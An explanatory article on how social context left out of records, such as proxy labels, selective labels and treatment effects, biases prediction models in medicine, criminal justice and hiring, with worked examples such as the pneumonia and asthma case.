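# How missing social context biases machine learning in medicine, criminal justice and hiring

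## What a prediction model sees and what it cannot see

A prediction model is a computer program that estimates something unknown about a person from facts already on file. Hospitals use such models to identify patients who may need more care than they are getting. Judges in some American courts consult them when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Employers use them to sort job applications. Developers increasingly build these models with machine learning, in which a computer works out the rules from past cases instead of the developers writing them.

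The past cases that a prediction model learns from come from records that institutions kept for other purposes. Hospitals keep billing records to get paid, and police forces log arrests to process them. These records leave out most of the circumstances that produced them, such as whether a patient could get time off to see a doctor or how many officers patrolled a street. Social context here means the circumstances and institutional practices that shaped a record, or that will shape the effects of a decision, but that are missing from the data. A model built without it can perpetuate old inequalities while scoring well on every ordinary test of accuracy.

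### Early history

Concern about this predates machine learning. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces it to Joseph Weizenbaum, who worked on one of the first banking computers in the 1950s and argued that computerisation helped large institutions entrench their existing structures.

A well-documented early case comes from St George's Hospital Medical School in London, where a member of staff, Dr Franglen, wrote a program to take over the first screening of applicants, partly to save work and partly to remove inconsistencies between the human selectors. He studied how the selectors chose and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with their gradings, so it passed the obvious test of agreeing with the experts. By 1982 it did all the initial selection. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place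 of birth, and it marked down women and applicants from racial minorities regardless of their academic record. Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that the school had discriminated, and that as many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of sex or racial origin. *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial on the case in the *British Medical Journal*, observed that the program introduced no new bias and merely reflected what was already in the system.

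In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum introduced terms for three kinds of bias. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarizes them, preexisting bias has its roots in social institutions and practices, technical bias comes from technical constraints, and emergent bias arises in the context of use. Barocas and Selbst (2014) used American employment law to examine what happens when a computer learns its rules from data, in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, published in the *California Law Review* in 2016. They argued that the resulting discrimination is usually unintentional, which makes its source hard to find and to explain to a court. They also warned that where past discrimination has tainted the data, there is often no obvious way to adjust the data to remove it.

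### How a model learns from past cases

Machine learning in all three fields uses supervised learning, which starts from a table with one row per person. Most columns hold inputs, the recorded facts that the model uses to make its prediction. One column holds the label, the recorded result that the model is trained to predict. The developer keeps some rows back for testing. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) gives an example that splits 1,000 people into 600 for training, 100 for choosing between versions of the model and 300 for the final test. A computer then searches for the formula whose results for the training rows come closest to their labels.

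Suppose the training data include 100 defendants with identical inputs, all under 25 with two earlier arrests, and police arrested 30 of them again within a year. Those 30 are labeled 1 and the other 70 are labeled 0. Because their inputs are identical, the model must give all 100 the same score *s*. If the developer measures error by squaring the distance between score and label, the total error is 30(1 − *s*)² + 70*s*², which is smallest when *s* = 0.30. The score closest to the labels is therefore the share of similar past cases labeled 1. Real models pool information across thousands of overlapping groups and can use very complicated formulas, but they estimate the same quantity.

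That calculation uses only what is in the table, but the decision-maker usually cares about something outside it. This is the true outcome, such as illness in medicine, offending in criminal justice or good work in hiring. Where nobody recorded the true outcome, developers train the model on a proxy label, a recorded result that stands in for it.

| Case | Typical inputs | Proxy label | True outcome | Context the table lacks |
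|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score that selects patients for extra care | Age, diagnoses, past visits | Cost of care over the next year | Illness | Whether the patient could reach and afford care |
| Score that informs release before trial | Age, current charge, earlier arrests | New arrest | Offending | How closely police watch the area |
| Tool that ranks résumés | Degree, college, years of experience | Past hiring decision or manager's rating | Good work | What earlier managers liked and disliked |

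Medical cost depends on who gets treated as well as who is sick, so using it to measure need can be misleading. The problem is easy to miss because cost looks like a reasonable measure. Ghassemi and Nsoesie's *In medicine, how do we machine learn anything real?* (2022) cites a commercial score of this type that was less likely to refer sicker Black patients for additional care. They add that researchers in their field have often treated labels as fact, for instance by assuming that a diagnosis in an electronic record is accurate and building a model to predict it.

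*Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) distinguishes recorded reoffending from actual reoffending. Someone setting a sentence presumably wants to know whether the defendant will commit another crime, caught or not, but the records include only crimes for which police caught someone. In hiring, even the true outcome is vague. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), Barocas and Selbst told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces employment discrimination law, that an employer looking for "good" candidates must first define that word in measurable terms. They said that reasonable people will disagree about how to do so, and that some definitions can disadvantage protected groups more than others.

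Some labels record the outcome itself rather than a proxy. Court records, for example, show whether a defendant appeared in court. But they do not usually show whether a defendant who stayed away was evading trial or could not get off work.

### Two worlds with the same records

Even a good model with plenty of data would not correct for a proxy label, as a hypothetical example shows. Two districts have 1,000 residents each, and there are two different accounts of what happens in them.

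| | District 1 | District 2 |
|---|---|---|
| World A: residents who offend | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| World A: share of offenders whom police arrest | 20% | 40% |
| **World A: arrests on file** | **20** | **40** |
| World B: residents who offend | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) |
| World B: share of offenders whom police arrest | 20% | 20% |
| **World B: arrests on file** | **20** | **40** |

In World A, residents of the two districts offend at the same rate, but police catch twice as large a share of offenders in District 2. In World B, police catch the same share in both districts, but District 2 has twice as many offenders. The developer receives the same file either way, with 2,000 rows, 20 arrests in District 1 and 40 in District 2. The model will give residents of District 1 a score of 2% and residents of District 2 a score of 4%, and those scores will fit the arrests in the test rows equally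 well in both worlds. The scores rank the districts correctly in World B, but in World A they make District 2 look twice as dangerous as District 1 when the two have the same offending rate.

So long as police arrest only people who have offended, the relation is

recorded arrest rate = offending rate × share of offenders arrested.

The file supplies the left-hand side and neither of the terms on the right. A recorded rate of 4% fits 10% × 40% and 20% × 20%, but it fits 4% × 100% and 40% × 10% just as well. All that the file establishes is that at least 2% of District 1 and at least 4% of District 2 offended. District 2 could have fifty times as many offenders as District 1, or one twenty-fifth as many. (If police also arrest innocent people, there is a third unknown and even those minimums go.)

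More rows would not resolve the ambiguity. With a hundred times as many residents, the file would show 2,000 and 4,000 arrests, which could be explained in the same ways. More columns of the usual kind would not help either, because the equation holds separately for each group, such as men under 25 with one earlier arrest or women over 40 with none, and each group has its own pair of unknowns. A stronger model estimates the left-hand side more precisely, but that does not determine the two unknowns.

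Statisticians call a quantity not identifiable when different values of it would produce the same data. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of methods for data in which only some of the true cases are labelled, describes the general problem. A missing label can mean that true cases are rare or that few of them get labelled, and without added assumptions it is impossible to tell which from the data.

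Somebody therefore has to bring in an assumption from outside the data. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) argued in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* that most proposals for fair algorithms already rest on an unstated one, and they described two. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that the records essentially match the qualities that matter. The second, "we're all equal", is that groups do not differ in those qualities, so any gap in the records comes from the way people made them. World A fits the second assumption. World B fits a loose version of the first, because its records miss four offenders in five but miss the same share in each district, so comparisons between districts are still accurate.

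The choice can determine whether a model meets a criterion that Yeom and Tschantz call disparity amplification. A model amplifies disparity if the gap between groups in its output is larger than the gap between them in the true outcome. Say a model flags 2% of District 1 and 4% of District 2, a gap of two percentage points. With the same file, this model amplifies disparity in World A, where the true gap is zero, but not in World B, where the true gap is ten points. Yeom and Tschantz concede that it is often impossible to test for their criterion, and they doubt that either pure view holds in practice. They offer a range of intermediate views instead, set by a number for how biased the records are against a group. That is more realistic, but the file does not contain that number either.

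### Where context drops out

In the example of the two districts, the missing context is how the outcome came to be recorded. The same problem occurs outside policing. Suresh and Guttag describe a factory company whose managers count workers' errors at several sites to measure the quality of their work. Managers will find more errors at a site they monitor more strictly, and can then use the higher count to justify even stricter monitoring. In medicine, a diagnosis often stands in for having a condition, although doctors miss some conditions more often in some groups of patients. This kind of systematic difference between the label and the true outcome is called label bias.

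Social context can also be missing because of who was recorded. A defendant whom a judge keeps in jail cannot be arrested on the street, and a rejected applicant never gets a performance rating. Labels that exist only for people who were treated a certain way are called selective labels. Some groups may also be scarce among the people who are recorded. Barocas and Selbst imagine a firm with a few excellent older employees whose backgrounds differ from those of its many excellent younger ones. A model trained on the firm's records is unlikely to learn to value what the older group has in common.

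Underrepresentation and biased labels should be distinguished because they need different fixes. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two hypothetical colleagues. One builds a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. Adding more records of women who had heart attacks improves the model. The other colleague uses human assessors' ratings as labels to train a model that predicts a candidate's suitability from a résumé, and the model favours men. Collecting many more examples of women doesn't help, because the ratings of the new examples are biased in the same way.

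A model's predictions also depend on which inputs were kept. A résumé file includes the name of the applicant's college but little about what the applicant can do. Barocas and Selbst point out that employers rely on a college's reputation because it is easy to look up, although it may reveal very little about job skills, and that members of some protected groups graduate from prestigious colleges at lower rates. For members of these groups, the file has too little detail to distinguish capable applicants from others. Hospital records can also lack context. A record of a missed appointment does not usually include the reason, and Ghassemi and Nsoesie note that a model using past missed appointments is likely to disadvantage patients who could not pay for transport or childcare.

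Finally, social context matters in how a prediction is used. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a patient will probably miss an appointment. The clinic can book a second patient into the same slot, or it can offer the first patient a lift. The prediction is equally accurate in both cases, but the consequences for the patient are nearly opposite. Ghassemi and Nsoesie report that help with things like transport, housing or childcare cut missed appointments by an average of 9% across 12 clinics. In the courts, Suresh and Guttag describe tools that estimate the likelihood of a future crime. Officials have also used these tools to help decide the length of a sentence, which they were not built to do.

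Acting on a model's scores can also change the next batch of records, creating a feedback loop. If the police in World A respond to the 4% score by sending more patrols to District 2, and now catch 60% of its offenders instead of 40%, the file will show 60 arrests the following year even though offending has not changed. The new data will appear to confirm the score and then raise it.

### How much can be recovered

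A model can still pick up some of the facts its developer left out. Some inputs are proxy variables, which carry information about a missing fact, as surnames did about race at St George's. Barocas and Selbst describe a company, Evolv, which found that distance between home and workplace was among the best predictors of how soon an employee would quit. Evolv dropped the input, knowing that residential segregation could tie distance to race. Language models trained on huge amounts of text also have some broader knowledge of society. But a proxy variable improves the prediction of the label without correcting the label itself. In the example of the two districts, the input for the district reflects the intensity of policing in World A and the rate of offending in World B, but the model uses it identically in both.

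Missing context does not explain every unequal result. Barocas and Selbst separate models that are "not good enough" from models that are "too good", which reproduce a real inequality because their predictions are accurate. If World B is the true one, better records will not remove the gap between the districts. What to do about the gap is then a question about justice and the causes of offending, and further measurement would do little to answer it.

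When records are incomplete, extra assumptions can recover part of what is missing. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) presents a method for estimating the ratio of true rates between groups, though not the true rate in any one group, from records that identify only some victims. Suppose that every victim within a group is equally likely to be identified, and that patients with the same injuries are equally likely to be victims regardless of group. If, among patients with the same injuries, the records identify 6% of group A and 3% of group B as victims, then victims in group A are twice as likely to be identified. If the two groups also have the same recorded rate overall, the true rate in group B must be twice that in group A.

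This is a real gain, and it may be justified where doctors have good reason to think that the same injuries mean the same thing in everyone. Applying the same approach to the two districts would require people with the same inputs to offend at the same rate wherever they live, which is close to assuming World A from the start.

The surest way to tell the worlds apart is to measure the true outcome independently of the institution's records. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) did this for traffic policing in Florida. The researchers used more than 19 million location readings to measure the speeds of 222,838 drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft, so they knew how fast people drove whether or not an officer stopped them. At the same speed, drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24 to 33% more likely than white drivers to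 receive a speeding citation. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025) adds that the study found no discernible difference in speeding between the groups. This is World A, or very near it, and a model trained on the citations alone could not have detected that.

The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago cautions that the findings may not hold beyond Lyft's drivers or outside Florida. Speeding is also unusually easy to measure because a phone in the car records it continuously, while no similar instrument exists for theft or good work.

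## Tracing how the records were made

When nobody can measure the true outcome independently, a developer can still learn a lot by finding out how each record was made. Before any modelling, the developer asks of each column who wrote the entries, why they wrote them, and what could change the entries while the people they describe stayed the same. The last question is usually the most revealing. For example, if a new billing rule would change a column while the patients' health stayed the same, the column partly measures the billing rule.

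Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, give some medical examples. The date beside a diabetes code is the day a doctor made the diagnosis, which may be long after the disease began. The billing code for a visit may reflect reimbursement policy more than the patient's reason for coming. When practices received financial incentives to screen for depression, new depression-related diagnoses rose greatly, presumably without a matching change in how many patients were depressed. The data columns don't show any of this, so a developer has to ask the people who fill them in.

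### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known failure of this kind comes from a project in the mid-1990s that tried out machine learning on patients with pneumonia. The aim was to predict each patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit patients at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks, which are flexible models whose workings are hard to read, gave the most accurate predictions. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, report that on one dataset a network scored 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler and older method. (The score is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing gets 0.5.)

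The project also tried a method that produces readable if-then rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia, so the researchers asked them about the rule. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably also watch their breathing more closely and seek help sooner.

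Effective treatment can make high-risk patients look low-risk in hospital records. Suppose that without intensive care, pneumonia kills 20% of patients with asthma and 10% of other patients, and that intensive care cuts the death rate for asthmatic patients to 5%. If hospitals send every asthmatic patient to intensive care and nobody else, their records will show a death rate of 5% with asthma and 10% without. A model trained on those records will correctly predict that asthmatic patients die half as often as the others. If a hospital then sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, the asthmatic patients will lose the treatment that kept their risk low, and 20 out of every 100 will die instead of 5.

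Ordinary testing does not reveal this, because doctors treated the patients in the test rows the same way as those in the training rows, and the asthmatic patients did die at a rate of 5%. The score estimates how many patients will die if doctors carry on as before, but the hospital needs to know how many would die if it sent them home. In the example of the two districts, acting on the score produced new records that seemed to confirm it. If the hospital acted on this score, the new records would contradict it, but only after patients had died.

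It was lucky that the rule looked odd. If only a share *t* of asthmatic patients had gone to intensive care, their recorded death rate would have been 20% − 15% × *t*. If two thirds had gone, the rate would have been 10%, the same as for everyone else, and asthma would have appeared to make no difference. If one third had gone, it would have been 15%, and asthma would have looked like a moderate risk. A doctor would expect that result and have no reason to query it, but a hospital relying on the score would still underestimate the danger of sending these patients home.

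The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on real patients. They could have fixed the asthma problem, for instance by retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had spotted. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, and a network had learned that pregnancy lowers risk. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct that by changing one number.

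Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to a set of 14,199 pneumonia patients, 1,542 of whom had died. They used a generalized additive model, which fits a separate curve to each input and adds the curves together, so a reader can see on a graph how predicted risk changes with an input such as age. It was about as accurate as the old neural networks. The model again linked asthma to a lower risk of death, and did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients in these other two groups, like those with asthma, did better because they received earlier and more aggressive care.

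The graphs also showed how people had filled in the form. In the heart rate column, 91% of patients had a zero, and no patient had a value between 40 and 120. Apparently whoever prepared the data had entered zero for any rate that was normal or that nobody had measured. Most patients also had a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney trouble, and the model predicted a lower risk for them. This is likely because doctors seldom order the test for someone who looks healthy, so a zero partly reflected a doctor's impression that the patient was well.

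Whether the asthma pattern is a mistake depends on what the model is for. Caruana points out that an insurer setting money aside for patients' future care would want the low figure, because asthmatic patients will presumably keep getting intensive treatment. He recommends keeping such inputs in the model, where people can see and edit their effects.

### Signs of treatment in the risk curves

In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) developed a computer search for surprises like the asthma result across many inputs. Doctors often start a treatment when a measurement passes a round number. Biological risk tends to change smoothly, so if the death rate jumps or reverses near a round number, a change in treatment there is a likely explanation.

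They developed two statistical tests, both of which work on the curves of a generalized additive model. The first looks for jumps. It replaces a jump in the curve with a straight line and measures how much worse the new curve fits the deaths on file. Written out, the test statistic is

*T* = log P(*Y* | *X*, *f*) − log P(*Y* | *X*, *f̃*),

where *X* stands for the inputs, *Y* for the recorded deaths, *f* for the curve with the jump and *f̃* for the straightened version. A large positive value means that the jump fits the data better. The second test looks for reversals. It computes the slope at each point along the curve and finds places where rising risk turns into falling risk. It ignores dips, since a dip is usually just the healthy range with danger on either side. A peak in the middle, with lower risk for the patients whose readings are worst, is harder to put down to biology.

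The researchers examined pneumonia records from 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, and three successive sets of intensive-care records from one Boston hospital, the largest covering 76,540 hospitalizations. In the pneumonia records, after adjustment for the other inputs, the odds of death were more than 30% lower for patients with a history of chest pain, 20% lower for those with asthma and 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease. (The asthma figure does not independently confirm the earlier finding, because it comes from the same hospital database.)

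The intensive-care records are more informative because they include treatments. High blood sodium is dangerous, yet in all three sets the risk of death fell once sodium passed 150 milliequivalents per litre. Patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. In the newest set, doctors gave more water and electrolytes starting at about the sodium level where the risk fell. Creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, followed a similar pattern. Risk was highest at moderately raised levels, between 3 and 5 milligrams per decilitre, and the use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 and again at 6.

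The creatinine reversal was stronger in the newest records than in the previous set, and Lengerich and colleagues attribute the increase to more effective treatment. Better care can therefore make the data more misleading about who needs it. By contrast, jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 smoothed out over the decades as medical practice changed, though one at 80 remained.

The match with treatment records is better evidence than the doctors' educated guess about asthma, but it is still a correlation. Lengerich and colleagues say that establishing the cause would take prospective studies, and that some apparent jumps may only reflect too few patients in that range. The tests will also miss a treatment that lowers a curve evenly without breaking or reversing it. They help little with a yes-or-no input like asthma, which has no curve to inspect, so someone still has to know that the effect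 is in the wrong direction.

### The time on a laboratory order

Agniel and colleagues measured how much of this kind of information is in ordinary hospital data. Using the records of all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in one year, they tried to predict from 272 types of laboratory test who would be alive three years later. For 233 of the tests (86%), knowing that a doctor had ordered the test helped to predict survival, whatever the result. An order usually meant worse odds of survival, but it meant better odds for 22 tests, including cholesterol tests and others that doctors typically order at routine checkups.

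They then compared test results with test timing as predictors. For 210 of the tests, they could use pairs of consecutive orders for the same patient. They started from a model with only age, sex and race, then added either the results or the timing (the hour, the day of the week and the interval between the two orders). At least one of these improved the prediction for 174 tests, and for 118 of those, or 68%, the timing did better than the results. Much of that advantage came from the interval. When the models used a single order per patient, the result was the best single predictor for 106 tests and the hour for 104.

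Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am survived less often (85.4%) than patients tested at 4 pm whose count was abnormally low (93.0%) or abnormally high (91.4%). Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so the hour of the test reflects a doctor's worry, which may not appear anywhere else in the record. Being an inpatient explained only part of the link between timing and survival. The body's daily rhythms may explain some of the rest, at least for certain tests.

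Applying the three questions to that timestamp shows why it is a fragile input. A doctor created it by ordering a test for a patient who seemed ill. If the hospital moved its routine blood tests to 4 am, the timestamps would change while the patients stayed the same, and a model relying on them would start to overestimate the risk to healthy people. Agniel and colleagues nevertheless argue that developers should model such effects explicitly rather than treat them as noise, because they carry information about health. That seems right as long as a hospital keeps its routines, but they also warn that such a model might be useful only where its developers built it.

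The volume of a patient's records can also reflect how sick the patient is. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia and found that those in a high-risk category had about five times as many days with laboratory results as the healthiest. Developers can check how much their model relies on such differences in testing. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* reports control analyses that measured what the pattern of testing contributed to the predictions.

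### A question about friends and a count of mistakes

The same questions apply to records from policing. COMPAS, a commercial risk score for American courts, drew partly on a questionnaire. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) singles out a question about how many of a defendant's friends had been arrested. The defendant reports this number to officials assessing his risk. It could rise because police stepped up patrols where his friends live, or fall because defendants had learned how a high number affects the score and stopped answering honestly. Neither change would make the defendant more or less likely to offend. Arrest is used here as an input, but it depends on policing just as much as when it is used as a proxy label.

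In hiring, an employer might use the number of mistakes in a worker's personnel file as a label for good work. A supervisor records that number, perhaps to support a decision about pay, and it depends on how strictly the supervisor monitors the work, as in Suresh and Guttag's factory. If two workers at different sites each make 20 mistakes a month, but the first worker's supervisor checks half of the work and the second's checks a tenth, the files would show 10 mistakes for the first worker and 2 for the second. A model trained on these files would mark down applicants who resemble the first worker.

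If the supervisors pick the work to check at random and log how much they check, a developer can divide each count by the share of work checked (10 by a half, 2 by a tenth) and get 20 both times. Tracing a record can therefore uncover the missing share in another file that the developer was not sent. This will not work for arrests, because no police force can log the share of offences it detects without knowing about the ones it missed.

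### Seven sources of harm

Tracing how people made a record will not reveal problems that have other causes. Suresh and Guttag distinguish seven sources of harm in a model's life cycle.

| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data are accurate, but they reflect an unequal world | Text that links "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men |
| Representation bias | Some groups are scarce in the data | Pregnant people, perhaps 5% of adults aged 18 to 40 |
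| Measurement bias | A recorded fact matches the real one less well for some groups | Diagnoses that depend on judging a patient's pain |
| Aggregation bias | One model covers groups for whom the same input means different things | A local rapper's lyrics that look like threats |
| Learning bias | A choice made in training widens gaps in performance | Compressing a model, which hurts accuracy most on rare cases |
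| Evaluation bias | The test data do not resemble the people the model will meet | Two sets of face images with 7.4% and 4.4% dark-skinned women |
| Deployment bias | People use the model for a different problem from the one it solves | A reoffending score that helps to set a sentence |

Suresh and Guttag also describe the process in symbols. *X* stands for the real facts about people and *Y* for the true outcome. Sampling selects some of the people, and measurement then turns *X* and *Y* into the inputs *X′* and the label *Y′*. The developer wants a formula from *X* to *Y* but gets one from *X′* to *Y′*. Collecting more rows changes only the sampling, so it helped their heart attack model but not their hiring model, where the problem was in the measurement.

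The three questions mainly help find measurement bias. The pneumonia case doesn't fit that category well, because the problem can arise even when the records correctly show that patients had asthma and survived. It is closest to deployment bias, since the model predicts deaths under existing care and the hospital planned to use it to change that care. To notice the problem, a developer has to look beyond the record to the decision that the score will inform.

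### Three frames and five traps

Computer scientists learn to describe a system by its inputs and outputs and to ignore everything else, a habit known as abstraction. Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of a whole court or workplace, so nobody can establish it by examining only the tool used there. They distinguish three frames, or boundaries around what a developer examines.

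In the algorithmic frame, a developer asks only whether the scores match the labels. The pneumonia networks passed that test. In the data frame, a developer can also ask where the inputs and labels came from and whether to change them, as the researchers did when they questioned the asthma rule. The sociotechnical frame adds the people and institutions around the model. For pneumonia, that means the doctor who reads the score and the care the patient does or doesn't get as a result. In a pretrial case, it includes the judge who sees the risk score and decides whether to release the defendant, set bail or order detention. A guarantee that the scores treat racial groups alike is little evidence that detentions do too, unless it accounts for how judges respond to the scores.

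The five traps are ways of leaving out social context. Selbst and colleagues suggest working through them in the reverse of the paper's order, starting with the most basic, the solutionism trap, which is the failure to consider that the best answer may not be a technology. If a court wants to jail fewer people before trial, its advisers should compare a risk score with the current human process and with a policy of releasing everyone charged with a nonviolent offence, which needs no score.

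The ripple effect trap is forgetting that a new tool changes the system around it. Punishment has at least seven recognized purposes, including rehabilitation and deterrence. A dangerousness score puts a number on only one, keeping dangerous people off the streets, and courts may come to give that purpose more weight simply because it has a number.

Developers fall into the formalism trap when they treat fairness as only a formula. Proposed formulas conflict, and there is no mathematical way to choose between them. A résumé filter that wrongly passes an applicant wastes the employer's time on an interview, while a court tool that wrongly flags a defendant can keep someone in jail, so the two settings call for different priorities. Legally, the reason for a decision matters as well as the result. Firing a worker because of race is illegal, but firing the same worker for another reason may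 be legal.

The portability trap is expecting a tool to work as before in a new setting. Selbst and colleagues borrow an example from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French engineers' light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for the power. A risk score can fail similarly when it moves from one court district to another, as can a model that relies on 4 am blood tests when it moves to another hospital. The last trap, the framing trap, is leaving out part of the system that determines whether the outcome is fair, such as the judge.

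This conceptual argument explains well why a tool can pass every test and still do harm, but it is less helpful on where to stop adding social context. Judges respond to voters, and defendants miss court dates because of poverty, so each piece of context a developer adds leads to another. Selbst and colleagues accept that designing for every social circumstance is impossible, and recommend a boundary that includes at least one technical and one social element. For the pneumonia model, including the decision to send a patient to intensive care would have been enough. A pretrial score would probably need more than one social element, because police and prosecutors shaped the data before any judge saw the result.

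### Mapping a problem with the people affected

Developers may not know which parts of a system matter. *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) proposes that they work this out with people who live with the problem. The paper describes society as a complex adaptive system, one whose members keep reacting to each other, often after long delays. Nobody sees the whole system, but everyone involved has a causal theory, a partial and usually unspoken belief about what causes the problem. The people who fund and build a product normally decide what goes into it based on their own theories.

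Their method for making these theories explicit is community based system dynamics. It grew out of work by Jay Forrester, who began simulating supply chains in the 1950s and later simulated cities. Critics complained that his model of urban growth reflected its makers' assumptions and neglected those of city residents, and practitioners responded by involving residents in the modelling.

A group first draws a diagram in which arrows link causes to effects. In Martin and colleagues' lending example, borrowers who repay raise their group's average credit score, which brings the group more loans and more chances to repay. This is a reinforcing loop. The example also has a balancing loop, in which defaults lower the score and reduce lending, which limits further defaults. But once defaults have cut off lending to a group of borrowers, the reinforcing loop can run in reverse, because people who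 cannot borrow cannot build a record of repayment.

The next step is to turn the diagram into equations. The number of borrowers at time *t* is

*O*(*t*) = *O*(0) + ∫₀ᵗ (new loans − loans repaid − defaults) d*t*,

where each term in the brackets is a rate per year. If 1,000 people have loans at the start of a year, 200 take out new ones, 150 finish repaying and 80 default, then 970 remain. A computer can run such equations forward for years to compare policies. Martin and colleagues simulated 20 years of lending, with a lower credit score cutoff or longer loan terms for people with low scores beginning in year 10.

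The method is relevant to missing context because a group can include causes for which it has no data. Leaving a cause out means assuming that its effect is zero, which Martin and colleagues regard as probably the worst assumption available. Where there are no measurements, the group can use estimates from people with experience and vary them to see whether the conclusions change. Drawing the map does not verify those estimates, however. Residents of the two districts could draw a diagram of World A that would supply the assumption missing from the arrest file, but somebody would still have to find out whether that assumption was true.

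There is little evidence that such mapping changes the models developers build. In *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (2020), Martin and colleagues discuss the health score that used cost as a proxy label for need. They say equitable participation by African Americans with experience of the healthcare system would likely have prevented the error. This is plausible, since such patients could have explained why sick people sometimes spend little, but nobody tested it.

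Later work has produced maps and software for making them. *Advancing Community Engaged Approaches to Identifying Structural Drivers of Racial Bias* (2023) describes a simulation of racial bias in diagnostic algorithms that researchers built with a community group. The discussion led the researchers to revise their initial picture of the problem. The group also identified delays that a table of patient records would not show, such as the time it takes for people to update their memory of how medicine has treated them. Participation changed the map, but changing a diagnostic algorithm would be a further step. *SYMBIOSIS* (Sethi, Martin and Klu, 2025) describes a platform that translates such maps into ordinary language and back, and presents it as groundwork for future research.

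Surveys of participation in AI projects more broadly suggest that participants seldom influence the model itself. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 projects and found that only 8 let participants influence the type of model, its inputs, its objective or its decision thresholds. Most limited participants to aspects of the user interface. Interviews for *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) showed that the experts who acted as go-betweens had usually started the projects themselves.

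One exception is a project described by Suresh and Guttag, which hired people from the community to interpret tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago. The people hired identified meanings that general language tools had missed, which directly improved the labels. Another exception, one of the nine projects in *The Right to AI* (2025), changed how an algorithm allocated donations so that more went to organizations serving communities with higher poverty and limited access to food. Neither project used system dynamics, but both show that the knowledge of people outside a system can change what it does when those people have a say over its labels or goals.

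Community influence on a project is hard to trace partly because of how it is reported. *Voices in the Loop* (2026), which catalogues participatory projects from public documents, distinguishes influence on decisions from mere consultation. It notes that the evidence of influence is often a narrative, which is hard to verify. A team could make the community's influence easier to check by recording its intended label, inputs and cutoff before the first community meeting and again after the last.

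## Choosing what the model should predict

After tracing how people made each column of a table, a developer has to choose one column as the label. The goal is usually vague at first, such as finding the patients who need more help, so the developer has to translate it into a recorded value, such as the dollars an insurer paid for each patient. The model then learns to predict that value, even if it doesn't match the original goal.

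### How a model learns label bias

A model that minimises squared error gives each person the average label of similar past cases, as with the 100 defendants who all scored 0.30. Write *Y* for the true outcome, *Y′* for the label and *x* for a person's inputs. With plenty of data,

score(*x*) = E[*Y′* | *x*] = E[*Y* | *x*] + E[*Y′* − *Y* | *x*],

where E[ · | *x*] means the average among people with inputs *x*. The decision-maker wants E[*Y* | *x*], the average true outcome. The last term is the average gap between label and truth, and nothing in the training data separates the two.

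If the gap between the label and the truth has the same average for everyone, as is usually the case with random clerical errors, the scores still rank people correctly. But if the gap varies with the inputs, the model learns it as if it were a real difference between people. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) proves that adding inputs generally improves predictions of the truth when the label differs from it only by independent random noise, but that an extra input can make predictions worse when the gap is systematic.

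Suppose a hospital wants to enrol its sickest patients in a programme of extra care. Need could in theory be measured in units, but nobody has a record of it. In group A, each unit of need leads to $1,000 of care. Patients in group B have more trouble getting to a doctor, so each unit leads to only $700. The hospital trains a model to predict cost and enrols everyone whose predicted cost is at least $8,000.

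| Patient's need | Cost in group A | Cost in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | $8,000 (enrolled) | $5,600 (left out) |
| 10 | $10,000 (enrolled) | $7,000 (left out) |
| 12 | $12,000 (enrolled) | $8,400 (enrolled) |

A patient in group A qualifies at a need of 8, but a patient in group B qualifies only at a need of about 11.4 (8,000 ÷ 700). If the hospital converts need into dollars at group A's rate, the gap term in the equation is zero for group A and minus $300 per unit of need for group B.

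Hiding the patients' group from the model would not necessarily help. Suppose its only input is last year's cost, and everyone's need stays the same from year to year. The model will correctly predict that each patient will cost the same as last year, but the cut-offs will still be 8 and 11.4.

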